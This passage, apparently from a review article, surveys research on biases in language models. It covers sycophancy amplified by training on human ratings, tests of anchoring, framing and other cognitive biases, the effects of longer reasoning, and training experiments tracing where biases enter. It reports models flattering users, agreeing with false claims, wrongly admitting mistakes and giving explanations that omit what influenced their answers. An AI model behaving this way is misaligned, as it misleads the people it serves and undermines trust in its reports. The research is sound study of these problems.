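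In simulations where people demonstrated what they wanted, fitting β worked better than setting it to 1 when people had myopic or extremal biases, but made no difference when they were optimistic. The fitted β for optimistic people varied more between goals, so a value learnt on one goal was less useful for the next. For some strengths of optimism, the noise formula did not match the person's behaviour under any goal. Even where fitting helped, the results were often much worse than those of a program given the true bias. Ghosal and colleagues also found that it is safer to set β too low than too high, since a program that overestimates people's rationality draws overconfident conclusions from their mistakes.

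### How ratings teach a model to flatter

Developers of language models use a version of the noise assumption when they finetune on human approval. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. A second network, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

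This is the noisy-rational formula for two options, with β set to 1. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly. The formula allows for random mistakes by the raters, but not for a consistent bias. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model will treat agreement as something people value, just as the shopping assistant did with tea.

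In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all finetuned on human feedback. The assistants praised writing more if the user claimed to like it. When a user objected to an answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce accuracy by up to 27 percent.

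The researchers then looked for the cause in 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected from raters. They used GPT-4 to label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features. Other things being equal, raters preferred truthful answers, but they also preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of their choices, though the effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

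In another test, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected the user or convincingly agreed. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the flattering answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering answer higher 45 percent of the time. Human raters also chose the true answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters were judging replies to other people's mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so some of them may have found the false answer convincing.

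### How a slight lean grows

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In an idealised version of the training, the model's new probability for each answer is:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × r)

Here k is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose that a model agrees with a user's false claim 30 percent of the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction in 60 percent of comparisons. By the reward model's formula, agreement then scores 0.405 points more than correction. These invented numbers give the following results:

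| Strength of training, k | How often the model agrees with the false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

The model ends up choosing agreement far more consistently than the raters did, so the training amplifies their bias. But the training works on answers the model already gives, so if the model never agreed with the false claim, there would be no agreeing answers to reinforce. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most of the flattery in three families of open models was present before this stage of training.

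Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The more answers they generated to one of these questions, the more likely the highest-scoring one was to be flattering. On the remaining questions, choosing the highest-scoring answer reduced flattery. Training on approval can therefore increase or reduce flattery, depending on what the raters reward.

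### Flattery in recent models

Recent models do much better on the 2023 tests. In *Narration-of-Thought (2026)*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no sycophantic answers to questions like these, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano gave very few. The samples were small. The paper interprets the result as a sign that the tests have become too easy for recent models.

Subtler flattery is still common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave requests for personal advice to 11 models, which endorsed what the user had done about 50 percent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

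*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, October 2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies by sending each one 60 messages from a user who was leaning one way on a decision. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend among models released since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in three generations of Gemini models. The average score rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, which was not reliably different from the Gemini 2.0 score.

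It is unclear how much flattery people want. In two experiments with about 1,600 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers 9 percent higher in quality than non-flattering ones and were more willing to use the flattering model again. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, with one they had instructed to flatter more. Participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. The two results are compatible if people like some flattery, but not much more than current models already supply.

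The ratings could come from people who want agreement or from people who want good advice but are swayed by agreement, and neither result shows which. A developer who trains against flattery is making a normative assumption that the second description is right.

### What would make the flattery fade

More ratings of the same kind would not make this bias fade. If raters prefer agreement 60 percent of the time, extra ratings will only make the estimate of that 60 percent more precise, and agreement will still score 0.405 points more. In the proofs by Shapira and colleagues, the amplification remains even with unlimited ratings. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment (2026)* argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because agreement goes along with perceived quality and a choice between two answers can't fully separate them. This is right about questions where raters lean towards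 agreement, but it goes too far as a claim about all ratings, since correction scored higher on most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tested.

To reduce flattery, the ratings would have to carry different information. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the judgements of more people or helping raters assess answers. Combining judgements removes scattered errors but not a bias that most raters share. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery will be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the question. If so, using separate raters would help.

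Changing a reward model's prompt can make the answers it favors more truthful, even without new ratings. Sharma and colleagues took the reward model behind Claude 2 and added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. Choosing answers by these new scores gave more truthful results than choosing by the original ones.

Developers could also reward answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, so that approval plays no part. So far, this does not appear to reduce flattery. Yang and colleagues used three tests of flattery on two families of models, before and after a final stage of training on checkable answers. Flattery scores rose in five of the six comparisons, though most of the changes were small.

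The remaining option is to remove the bias deliberately. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false claim, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing flattery. In the example above, that penalty is 0.405 points, which equals the advantage the raters gave to agreement. To apply it, developers must be able to detect agreement reliably and know which claims are false. The penalty only prevents an increase, so the model in the example would still agree with the false claim 30 percent of the time.

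## Language models given tests designed for people

Language models can pick up biases other than flattery from people, and psychologists already have tests for many of these. Researchers have given models tests for anchoring, base-rate neglect and dozens of other biases, mainly to see whether they err in the same direction as people. Some have also compared older models with newer ones, or quick answers with longer reasoning, to see whether the biases fade.

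Early results suggested that human biases might carry over into language models. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave classic problems to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which made several human errors, including the Linda fallacy. In the same year, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues tested models on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Larger models made more of these intuitive errors than smaller ones, but the errors mostly disappeared in ChatGPT. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) interprets this as an early sign that training a model to be a chatbot also changes its biases.

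### Two versions of one question

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) wrote templates for 30 biases and used GPT-4o to fill them in, producing 30,000 pairs of questions about managers' decisions. In one pair, the model plays a marketing manager who must decide what share of a budget to spend promoting a new service. The control version asks for a share between 0 and 100 percent, in steps of 10. The treated version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87 percent. A model that picks a larger share after reading this number has anchored on it.

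One way to score such a pair is to divide the shift in the answer by the largest shift the scale allows. Kraishan uses this formula:

s = k × (mean treated answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. If a model picks option 4 in the control version and option 6 in the treated one, on a scale of 11 options, and people also shift upwards, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. A score of zero means the detail made no difference, and a negative score means the model moved the opposite way from people.

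Malberg and colleagues subtract in the other order and divide by the larger answer. The most common form of their score is:

score = k × (control answer − treated answer) / larger of the two answers

A shift from 4 to 6 scores 0.33 under this formula, while a shift from 8 to 10 scores 0.2, so the sizes of the two scores are not directly comparable.

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models that were current in 2024. The average score was positive for 24 of the 30 biases, though often close to zero. It was 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Two biases were strongly reversed. Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, but the models preferred to sell the ones that had fallen. People also tend to prefer leaving things as they are, while the models favoured change.

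The overall size of a model's scores is harder to interpret. Malberg and colleagues included a program that chose its answers at random. Its scores averaged zero because it leaned neither way, but their average absolute value was 0.54, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the language models. Inconsistent answers can therefore look like strong bias when a measure ignores direction. A model can also seem unbiased because it can't do the task. The smallest Llama model had the lowest average absolute value, but it failed to choose an option in a third of the tests.

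Neither a model's size nor its general ability clearly predicted how biased it was. A larger survey, *The Bias is in the Details*, also found wide variation. Its 45 models gave answers consistent with a human bias in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases.

### Preferences and beliefs

People make errors about facts and probabilities, and they are also inconsistent in what they want. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested language models for the two separately, with ten questions about beliefs and six about preferences. They used a large model, a smaller version and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and each of the 12 models answered every question 100 times.

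One preference question has two parts. In the first, you have received $1,000 and can choose between $500 more for certain and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you have received $2,000 and can choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the certain option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second.

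This pattern violates expected utility theory, the usual standard of rational choice, under which people should judge an option by its final outcomes and their probabilities. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the human pattern in all their 100 runs, although each prompt contained both parts. Llama 3 70B took the certain option both times, which is consistent with the theory.

The table counts the questions on which each large model gave mostly human-like answers about preferences, or mostly correct answers about beliefs.

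| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Correct on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Newer models answered preference questions more like people than older models did, and they answered belief questions more accurately. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, and its successor, Claude 3 Opus, did so for four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same way, although the increase in human-like preferences was not statistically significant.

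Bini and colleagues offer two conjectures about the cause, neither of which they test in the paper. Larger and newer models may rely more on training from human feedback, which would pull their preferences towards those of the people giving the feedback. These models may also have more data and computing power, which would help them answer questions about probability correctly.

A forecasting task showed that the improvement in beliefs had limits. The models saw a chart of a series in which each value was a fixed fraction of the one before, plus random noise. If the fraction is 0.6 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 30 for the next value and about 4 for five steps ahead. People tend to expect the latest value to persist longer than it does. The smaller models made the same mistake when they forecast the next value, while the large ones were close to correct. But the large models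 also made this mistake when forecasting five steps ahead.

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases by changing the prompt. One sentence telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on preferences and 3 on beliefs. Adding a four-step guide to expected utility did not reduce bias. Instead adding a summary of common human errors and telling the models to avoid them lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points.

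Most biases were tested with only one question, and a model usually gave the same answer nearly every time. The 100 runs therefore show that the answer was stable, but not that the model would respond the same way to a differently worded test of the same bias. Some of the preferences are also not clearly errors. All four large models preferred a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, as most people do, and not everyone considers this foolish. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the trend may not have continued in newer ones.

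### Longer reasoning

Psychologists often blame biases on fast, intuitive thinking and expect slower thinking to correct them. If the same were true of language models, those that write out their reasoning should become less biased the longer they reason.

Kraishan tested this in October 2026 with 30 questions from Malberg and colleagues' collection, five for each of six biases. The seven models came from four families, each with a reasoning model and a counterpart that answered directly. In the OpenAI family, GPT-5.1 filled both roles, with its reasoning turned on or off. Kraishan set reasoning limits of up to 8,192 tokens and collected 12,350 responses.

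Reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Their scores, ignoring direction, were 0.031 higher on average. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 16 percent of the time (p = .157), so it is not good evidence that reasoning makes bias worse. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074, so reasoning probably reduces bias on these questions by little, if at all. Even a reduction of 0.010 would be small compared with the counterparts' average score of about 0.25.

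The models often reasoned much less than the limits allowed. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 437 and 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged between about 1,300 and 1,600, and often exceeded the lowest limit. None of the four became reliably less biased with longer reasoning, but the experiment did not test reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

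A simpler change may have helped a little. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell on all five questions. The average score fell by only 0.015, from about 0.16, and with so few questions the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057).

Other experiments have found that reasoning helps with particular biases. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) cites a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which conversational models chose differently when the same risky options were presented as gains or as losses, while reasoning models did not. Kraishan notes that two reasoning models in *The Bias is in the Details* resisted framing better than the other models but did no better on other biases.

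The type of question may explain this. A model that works out the final outcomes of a risky choice can discover that both wordings describe the same outcomes. But in the budget question, no calculation gives the right share to spend, so it is not obvious how longer reasoning would reveal the anchor's influence.

### Why two studies of the same questions disagree

Kraishan's results on the direction of the biases are much more surprising, because only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing decision because it was one's own) went the opposite way in all seven models. Yet Malberg and colleagues, who wrote the questions, found all four in the human direction. The table gives the average scores from both studies.

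| Bias | Malberg and colleagues | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.39 | +0.16 |
| Framing | +0.41 | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | +0.33 | −0.59 |
| Confirmation bias | +0.15 | −0.14 |
| Availability (judging an event likelier after a recent example) | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | +0.07 | −0.07 |

Kraishan suggests three possible reasons. His models were newer, he averaged ten answers to each version instead of using one, and he drew only five questions per bias. With so few questions, only the reversal of framing was statistically reliable. He also suggests that training may have made the models overcorrect for human biases.

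Another possibility comes from the formulas, because Malberg and colleagues subtract the treated answer from the control answer, while Kraishan does the opposite. Suppose a model shows the human framing effect by rating a product 6 out of 7 when the control version describes it positively and 4 when the treated version describes it negatively. With k set to 1, Malberg and colleagues' formula gives (6 − 4)/6, or +0.33, and Kraishan's gives (4 − 6)/6, or −0.33.

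Kraishan writes that he applied k as the original collection specifies. If he did not also reverse it to suit his own formula, ordinary human biases would appear as reversals. This would explain why confirmation bias and escalation have almost the same size in both columns but opposite signs. Anchoring could be unaffected, because Malberg and colleagues have a longer formula that can measure each answer's distance from a reference value, such as the anchor. The formulas alone do not prove that Kraishan made this mistake, but the data and code he has released could settle the question. Until someone checks, the reversals are weak evidence that newer models have overcorrected.

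Such a mistake would not change the finding about longer reasoning, which depends on the size of the scores and not their sign. However, Kraishan also reports that the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 drifted slightly further from the human direction as the models reasoned more. If the signs are reversed, they drifted towards the human biases instead.

A separate weakness of the loss-aversion questions is that a model can appear loss averse without giving losses any special weight. The questions offer a choice between a certain gain and a gamble with an even chance of winning λ times that amount or losing the amount itself, where λ is more than 2. Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as more profitable on average, but that is true only if λ is more than 3. If the certain gain is $100 and λ is 2.5, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 250 − 0.5 × 100, or $75, so a model that maximised its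 average winnings would take the $100 and appear loss averse. Even when the gamble is better on average, a model might refuse it because it avoids risk in general.

### Framing stronger than in people

In their own experiment, from November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand found that all six models they tested showed a framing effect in the same direction as people do. They used a well-known type of problem in which 600 people face a disease. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. People tend to choose the certain option when it is described as saving 200 people, but to gamble when it is described as letting 400 people die.

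The researchers wrote four problems of this kind, about a disease, a fund, a storm and a wildfire, and gave each one to the models in both wordings. In some runs, the models could first read up to four cards with more information about the options. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the certain option when the problem described gains rather than losses.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
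|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |

The cards seem to have weakened the bias in most models, but part of this may be an artefact. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, and the models already chose the certain option at least 83 percent of the time when the problem described gains. A push towards certainty could therefore mainly change their answers about losses, which would close the gap even if the wording still influenced them. The prompts with cards also had a different format from those without. In GPT-4o-mini, the bias returned with more cards, and the gap was larger with four cards than with none.

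Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original problems to 198 students. Among decisions that students made after reading one card or none, the gap was 19 points, smaller than any of the models' gaps without cards. This suggests that the models amplify the human bias, but the comparison is loose. The students always saw the gains first, and the losses concerned different topics, so the wording may not explain their whole gap. They also chose how many cards to read. All six models answered without a separate reasoning stage, so the experiment does not conflict with the finding that reasoning models resist this type of framing.

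Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people (*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, 2025). Omission bias is a preference for harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. Someone with this bias might refuse a vaccine with a small risk of serious side effects, even if the disease it prevents is more dangerous. A model with a stronger omission bias than its users could give them worse advice than they would have given themselves.

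*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) reviews this and other research and concludes that models typically exaggerate human biases. In one experiment it cites on social bias, researchers gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. Several models were more likely to match the speakers of African American English with low-status jobs, to convict them of crimes and to sentence them to death. The stereotypes behind these choices were more negative than anything people now willingly say. But when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the models described them positively.

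A direct question can therefore miss a social bias that an indirect test would reveal. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compare such models to people who sincerely reject a prejudice but still act on it. They argue that many biases have grown stronger in newer models, and they want public records of how each model performs on indirect tests. Their article is a commentary calling for action, and one of its authors owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning models.

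Models do not always amplify human biases, however. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5 made errors like the one in the Linda problem in 18.8 percent of its judgements, compared with 58.5 percent for people. This fits the earlier finding that models improved on questions about probability while their preferences became more human.

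### Biases without a human source

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also describe biases that models could not simply have copied from people. Models tend to prefer text written by a language model to text written by a person. They also rate their own writing above that of other models, even when human judges consider the two equally good. Most human authors had never seen a language model's writing, so models could hardly have learned a preference for it from them.

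In another experiment, models had to select people from invented social groups. They came to prefer some groups over others, even though the candidates were equally good and no earlier text could have contained prejudice about these groups. The paper's title, *Large language models develop novel social biases through adaptive exploration* (2025), attributes these preferences to how the models explored their options. Simple learning agents can develop similar preferences when early luck with one option leads them to neglect the others.

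The experiment with invented groups shows that a model can develop a bias without copying it from people. The bias may still resemble a human one, since people also form opinions of a group after a few encounters and then avoid the experiences that would correct them. Removing prejudice from the training text would not prevent this bias, because it comes from the model's own choices and their results.

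### Tests of newer models

The models in most of these experiments are at least a year old. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested several much newer models as agents that could search for information. It examined anchoring and the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. The table gives the size of each effect in points for the Anthropic and OpenAI models.

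| Model | Anchoring | Sunk cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 |

All ten models in the experiment showed anchoring. The effect ranged from 7.6 points in GLM-5 to 66 in MiniMax M2.5. Claude Fable 5 had the smallest effect of the Anthropic models, but its confidence interval, from 2.7 to 16.7, overlaps with that of Sonnet 5. Opus 5 showed more of both biases than the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, so the biases did not decline steadily from one version to the next.

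The effect seems to depend on how the anchor is presented, so a model may look free of anchoring in one setting and show a lot of it in another. In a condition labelled "passive", the shift was close to zero in nine of the ten models, including all those in the table.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* describes similarly mixed results from other researchers. In simulated price negotiations, reasoning models anchored less than other models. But in a separate experiment, anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even with prompts to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

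### Memory and mechanism

Psychologists published many of these problems decades ago, so the models' training text probably includes them, often with the right answer explained. A model could solve the Linda problem from memory and still make the error it tests for in an unfamiliar situation. All four large models in Bini and colleagues' experiment avoided this error in every run, but that doesn't show how they would judge probabilities in a new case.

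Recall could even produce the split between preferences and beliefs. Textbooks usually explain the correct answers to probability problems, but when they discuss preferences, they often report what most people chose. A model that recalled both would give correct answers about beliefs and human-like answers about preferences, without any influence from human feedback. Bini and colleagues' results cannot rule this out.

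New scenarios reduce the problem. No textbook contains the budget question about the telecommunications company, so a model that anchors on 87 percent is not just repeating a remembered answer. It may still recognise the type of question, because the new scenarios follow the designs of well-known experiments. Chandramouli and Gernand also reworded their problems, which affected the results. They had set 10 points as the limit for a negligible gap. With the original wording alone, GPT-4.1's gap was reliably within that limit only with four cards. When they included the reworded versions, two cards were enough.

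Similar answers can also have different causes. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin point out that a correct answer can come from sound reasoning, a memorised pattern, a search tool or a coincidence, and that a wrong answer can have just as many causes. In 2024 Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that models' errors on such tasks were mostly unlike human ones and highly inconsistent, so those scattered errors are not a bias.

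Language models and people can give similar answers but respond differently when the task changes. In the forecasting experiment, the large models became more biased when Bini and colleagues told them exactly what kind of process had produced the numbers, but the same information made no difference to people. The models and people may therefore have reached similar forecasts in different ways.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what influenced its answer. Kraishan cites experiments in which researchers added hints to questions. The hints changed the models' answers, but their explanations often didn't mention the hints.

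Anchoring, the bias that appears most consistently in these tests, may partly be a reasonable response to the question. If a colleague asks a manager whether she intends to spend more than 87 percent of a budget, the colleague may have a reason for picking that number. Gigerenzer made a similar point about the Linda problem. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* uses a design that can distinguish a reasonable response from a bias, presenting the same number either as the output of a random generator or as information from a reliable source. It makes sense for a model to move its estimate towards a number from a reliable source, but a model that also moves towards the random number has the bias.

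## Training experiments on where biases enter and whether they can be removed

Tests on finished models can show that a model anchors on numbers or prefers one dialect to another, but not where the bias came from. Two finished models usually differ in their pretraining text, design and finetuning, and chance also affects each training run. Any of these could explain why one model is more biased than the other. To find the cause, researchers have to train models that differ in only one respect, or test one model repeatedly during training.

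### How text carries associations

Before today's language models, much language software relied on word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, calculated from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity treats two lists as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

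Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, used this measure to look for human prejudices in embeddings. The journal *Science* published a version of their work in 2017. Their word-embedding association test compares two sets of words, such as flowers and insects, by how close they are to pleasant and unpleasant words. Each flower or insect w gets a score:

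s(w) = average cosine with the pleasant words − average cosine with the unpleasant words

The size of the effect is then:

effect = (average s of the flowers − average s of the insects) / standard deviation of s over all the flowers and insects

Suppose two flowers score 0.20 and 0.10, and two insects score 0.00 and −0.10. The averages differ by 0.20 and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.11, so the effect size is about 1.8, out of a maximum of 2.

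The test imitates the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories. People are faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the psychologists' word lists to an embedding built from 840 billion tokens of web text.

| Association | Effect in people | Effect in the embedding |
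|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant ones | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men's names with career words, women's names with family words | 0.72 | 1.81 |

The effects in the two columns have the same direction, but their sizes cannot be compared because one column reflects variation between people and the other reflects variation between words. The last row is therefore not evidence that the embedding amplified the stereotype.

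The same method also recovered facts. Across 50 occupations, how strongly a job's name was associated with female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of US workers in that job who were women. A program that learns from word statistics picks up facts and prejudices in the same way. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that the prejudices can be told apart from the facts only by their consequences, so removing them takes knowledge of society as well as an algorithm.

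### When the associations appear

The embedding was already trained, so the test could not show how its associations arose. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a language model saved during training. Most came from two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. Each test item was a pair of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so an unbiased model would score 50 percent.

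The scores rose early and then levelled off. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, they rose fastest within the first 7 percent of pretraining, about when the model was acquiring basic language skills.

To check whether the stereotypes came from word statistics, the researchers counted how often the words in each sentence occurred together in samples of the pretraining text. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

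PMI = log( probability of both words together / (probability of the first × probability of the second) )

If one word appears in 1 percent of passages and another in 20 percent, they would appear together in 0.2 percent by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.6 percent, that is three times the chance rate, and the PMI is about 1.1. At the start of training, PMI was unrelated to the models' preferences. From step 2,000 onwards, models tended to prefer the stereotype more strongly in pairs where the text favoured it more strongly.

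That is still a correlation, and models improve at almost everything during this period. A stronger test is to change the training text. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of the same design that other researchers had pretrained on different mixtures of web pages, books and other sources. Overall, the models had similar patterns of bias. Leaving out text from Reddit, a discussion site, brought gender scores closer to 50 percent on both tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions. Models trained on two of the text collections scored 61.0 and 61.9 percent on one of the tests, but a model trained on a mixture of the two, with three-quarters of the text from the second, scored 63.5 percent.

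Some of these differences may be due to chance. In a separate set of ten smaller models that differed only in their random seeds, scores on the same test had a standard deviation of 0.84 percentage points. On the other test, overall scores differed by less than 4 points between seeds, but scores for particular biases varied much more, by as much as 19 points for prejudice about physical appearance. All 25 mixtures were ordinary collections of text, and none was designed to remove the stereotypes.

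Bias doesn't always level off this early. Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) examined how Pythia models guess the gender of people in various jobs in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*. They found that bias could appear suddenly and did not always follow the model's general performance. The largest model they report on became increasingly confident in predicting "male" as training continued. Stopping its training early would have reduced its accuracy on a word-prediction test by 1.7 percent and improved its score on their fairness measure by 92.5 percent. An overall score that averages many kinds of stereotype could easily hide a change like this.

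### Swapping the finetuning data

These experiments concern stereotypes. For cognitive biases, the main evidence is *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), which examines whether such biases come from pretraining, finetuning or chance.

The researchers used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The models' developers had finetuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Finetuning a model on such data to follow instructions is called instruction tuning. The researchers measured 32 biases in each model they produced, most of them with the paired questions about managers' decisions that Malberg and colleagues wrote.

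They first repeated each model's original finetuning three times with different random seeds. Scores for some biases varied greatly between runs. OLMo's score for negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news extra weight, was −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10. A difference between two released models on a single bias may therefore be due to random variation in one training run. Scores averaged over the three runs were steadier, and had correlations of 0.49 and 0.59 with the scores of the developers' own finetuned models.

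They then swapped the data, finetuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. Models finetuned on the same data should show similar biases if the finetuning data determine them, while the swap should make little difference if pretraining does. The table gives the average scores for two of the biases. Belief bias here means recognising a valid argument more often when its conclusion is believable than when it concerns invented objects.

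| Model | Belief bias | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo finetuned on Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.52 |
| OLMo finetuned on Flan | −0.23 | 0.47 |
| T5 finetuned on Tulu-2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| T5 finetuned on Flan | 0.10 | 0.11 |

On these two biases, changing the finetuning data hardly mattered, while changing the pretrained model made a large difference. Many of the other biases did not divide so neatly, so Itzhak and colleagues compared all 32 at once. They treated each model's scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions and measured how far apart the models were. For each model, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from the other group. Its silhouette score is:

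silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

A score of 1 would mean that the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

| How the models are grouped | Average silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By finetuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

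Models that shared their pretraining were about 11 percent closer to each other than models that did not. Models that shared finetuning data were only about 4 percent closer, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers used a separate score for each of 6,000 scenarios, grouping models by pretraining and grouping them by finetuning data both gave significant results, but pretraining had the higher silhouette score (0.066 against 0.034).

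Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. Their comparison supports this, since pretraining explained more of the variation between models than the finetuning data did. But much of the variation remained unexplained, and the silhouette score of 0.104 is low, which means the groups overlap considerably.

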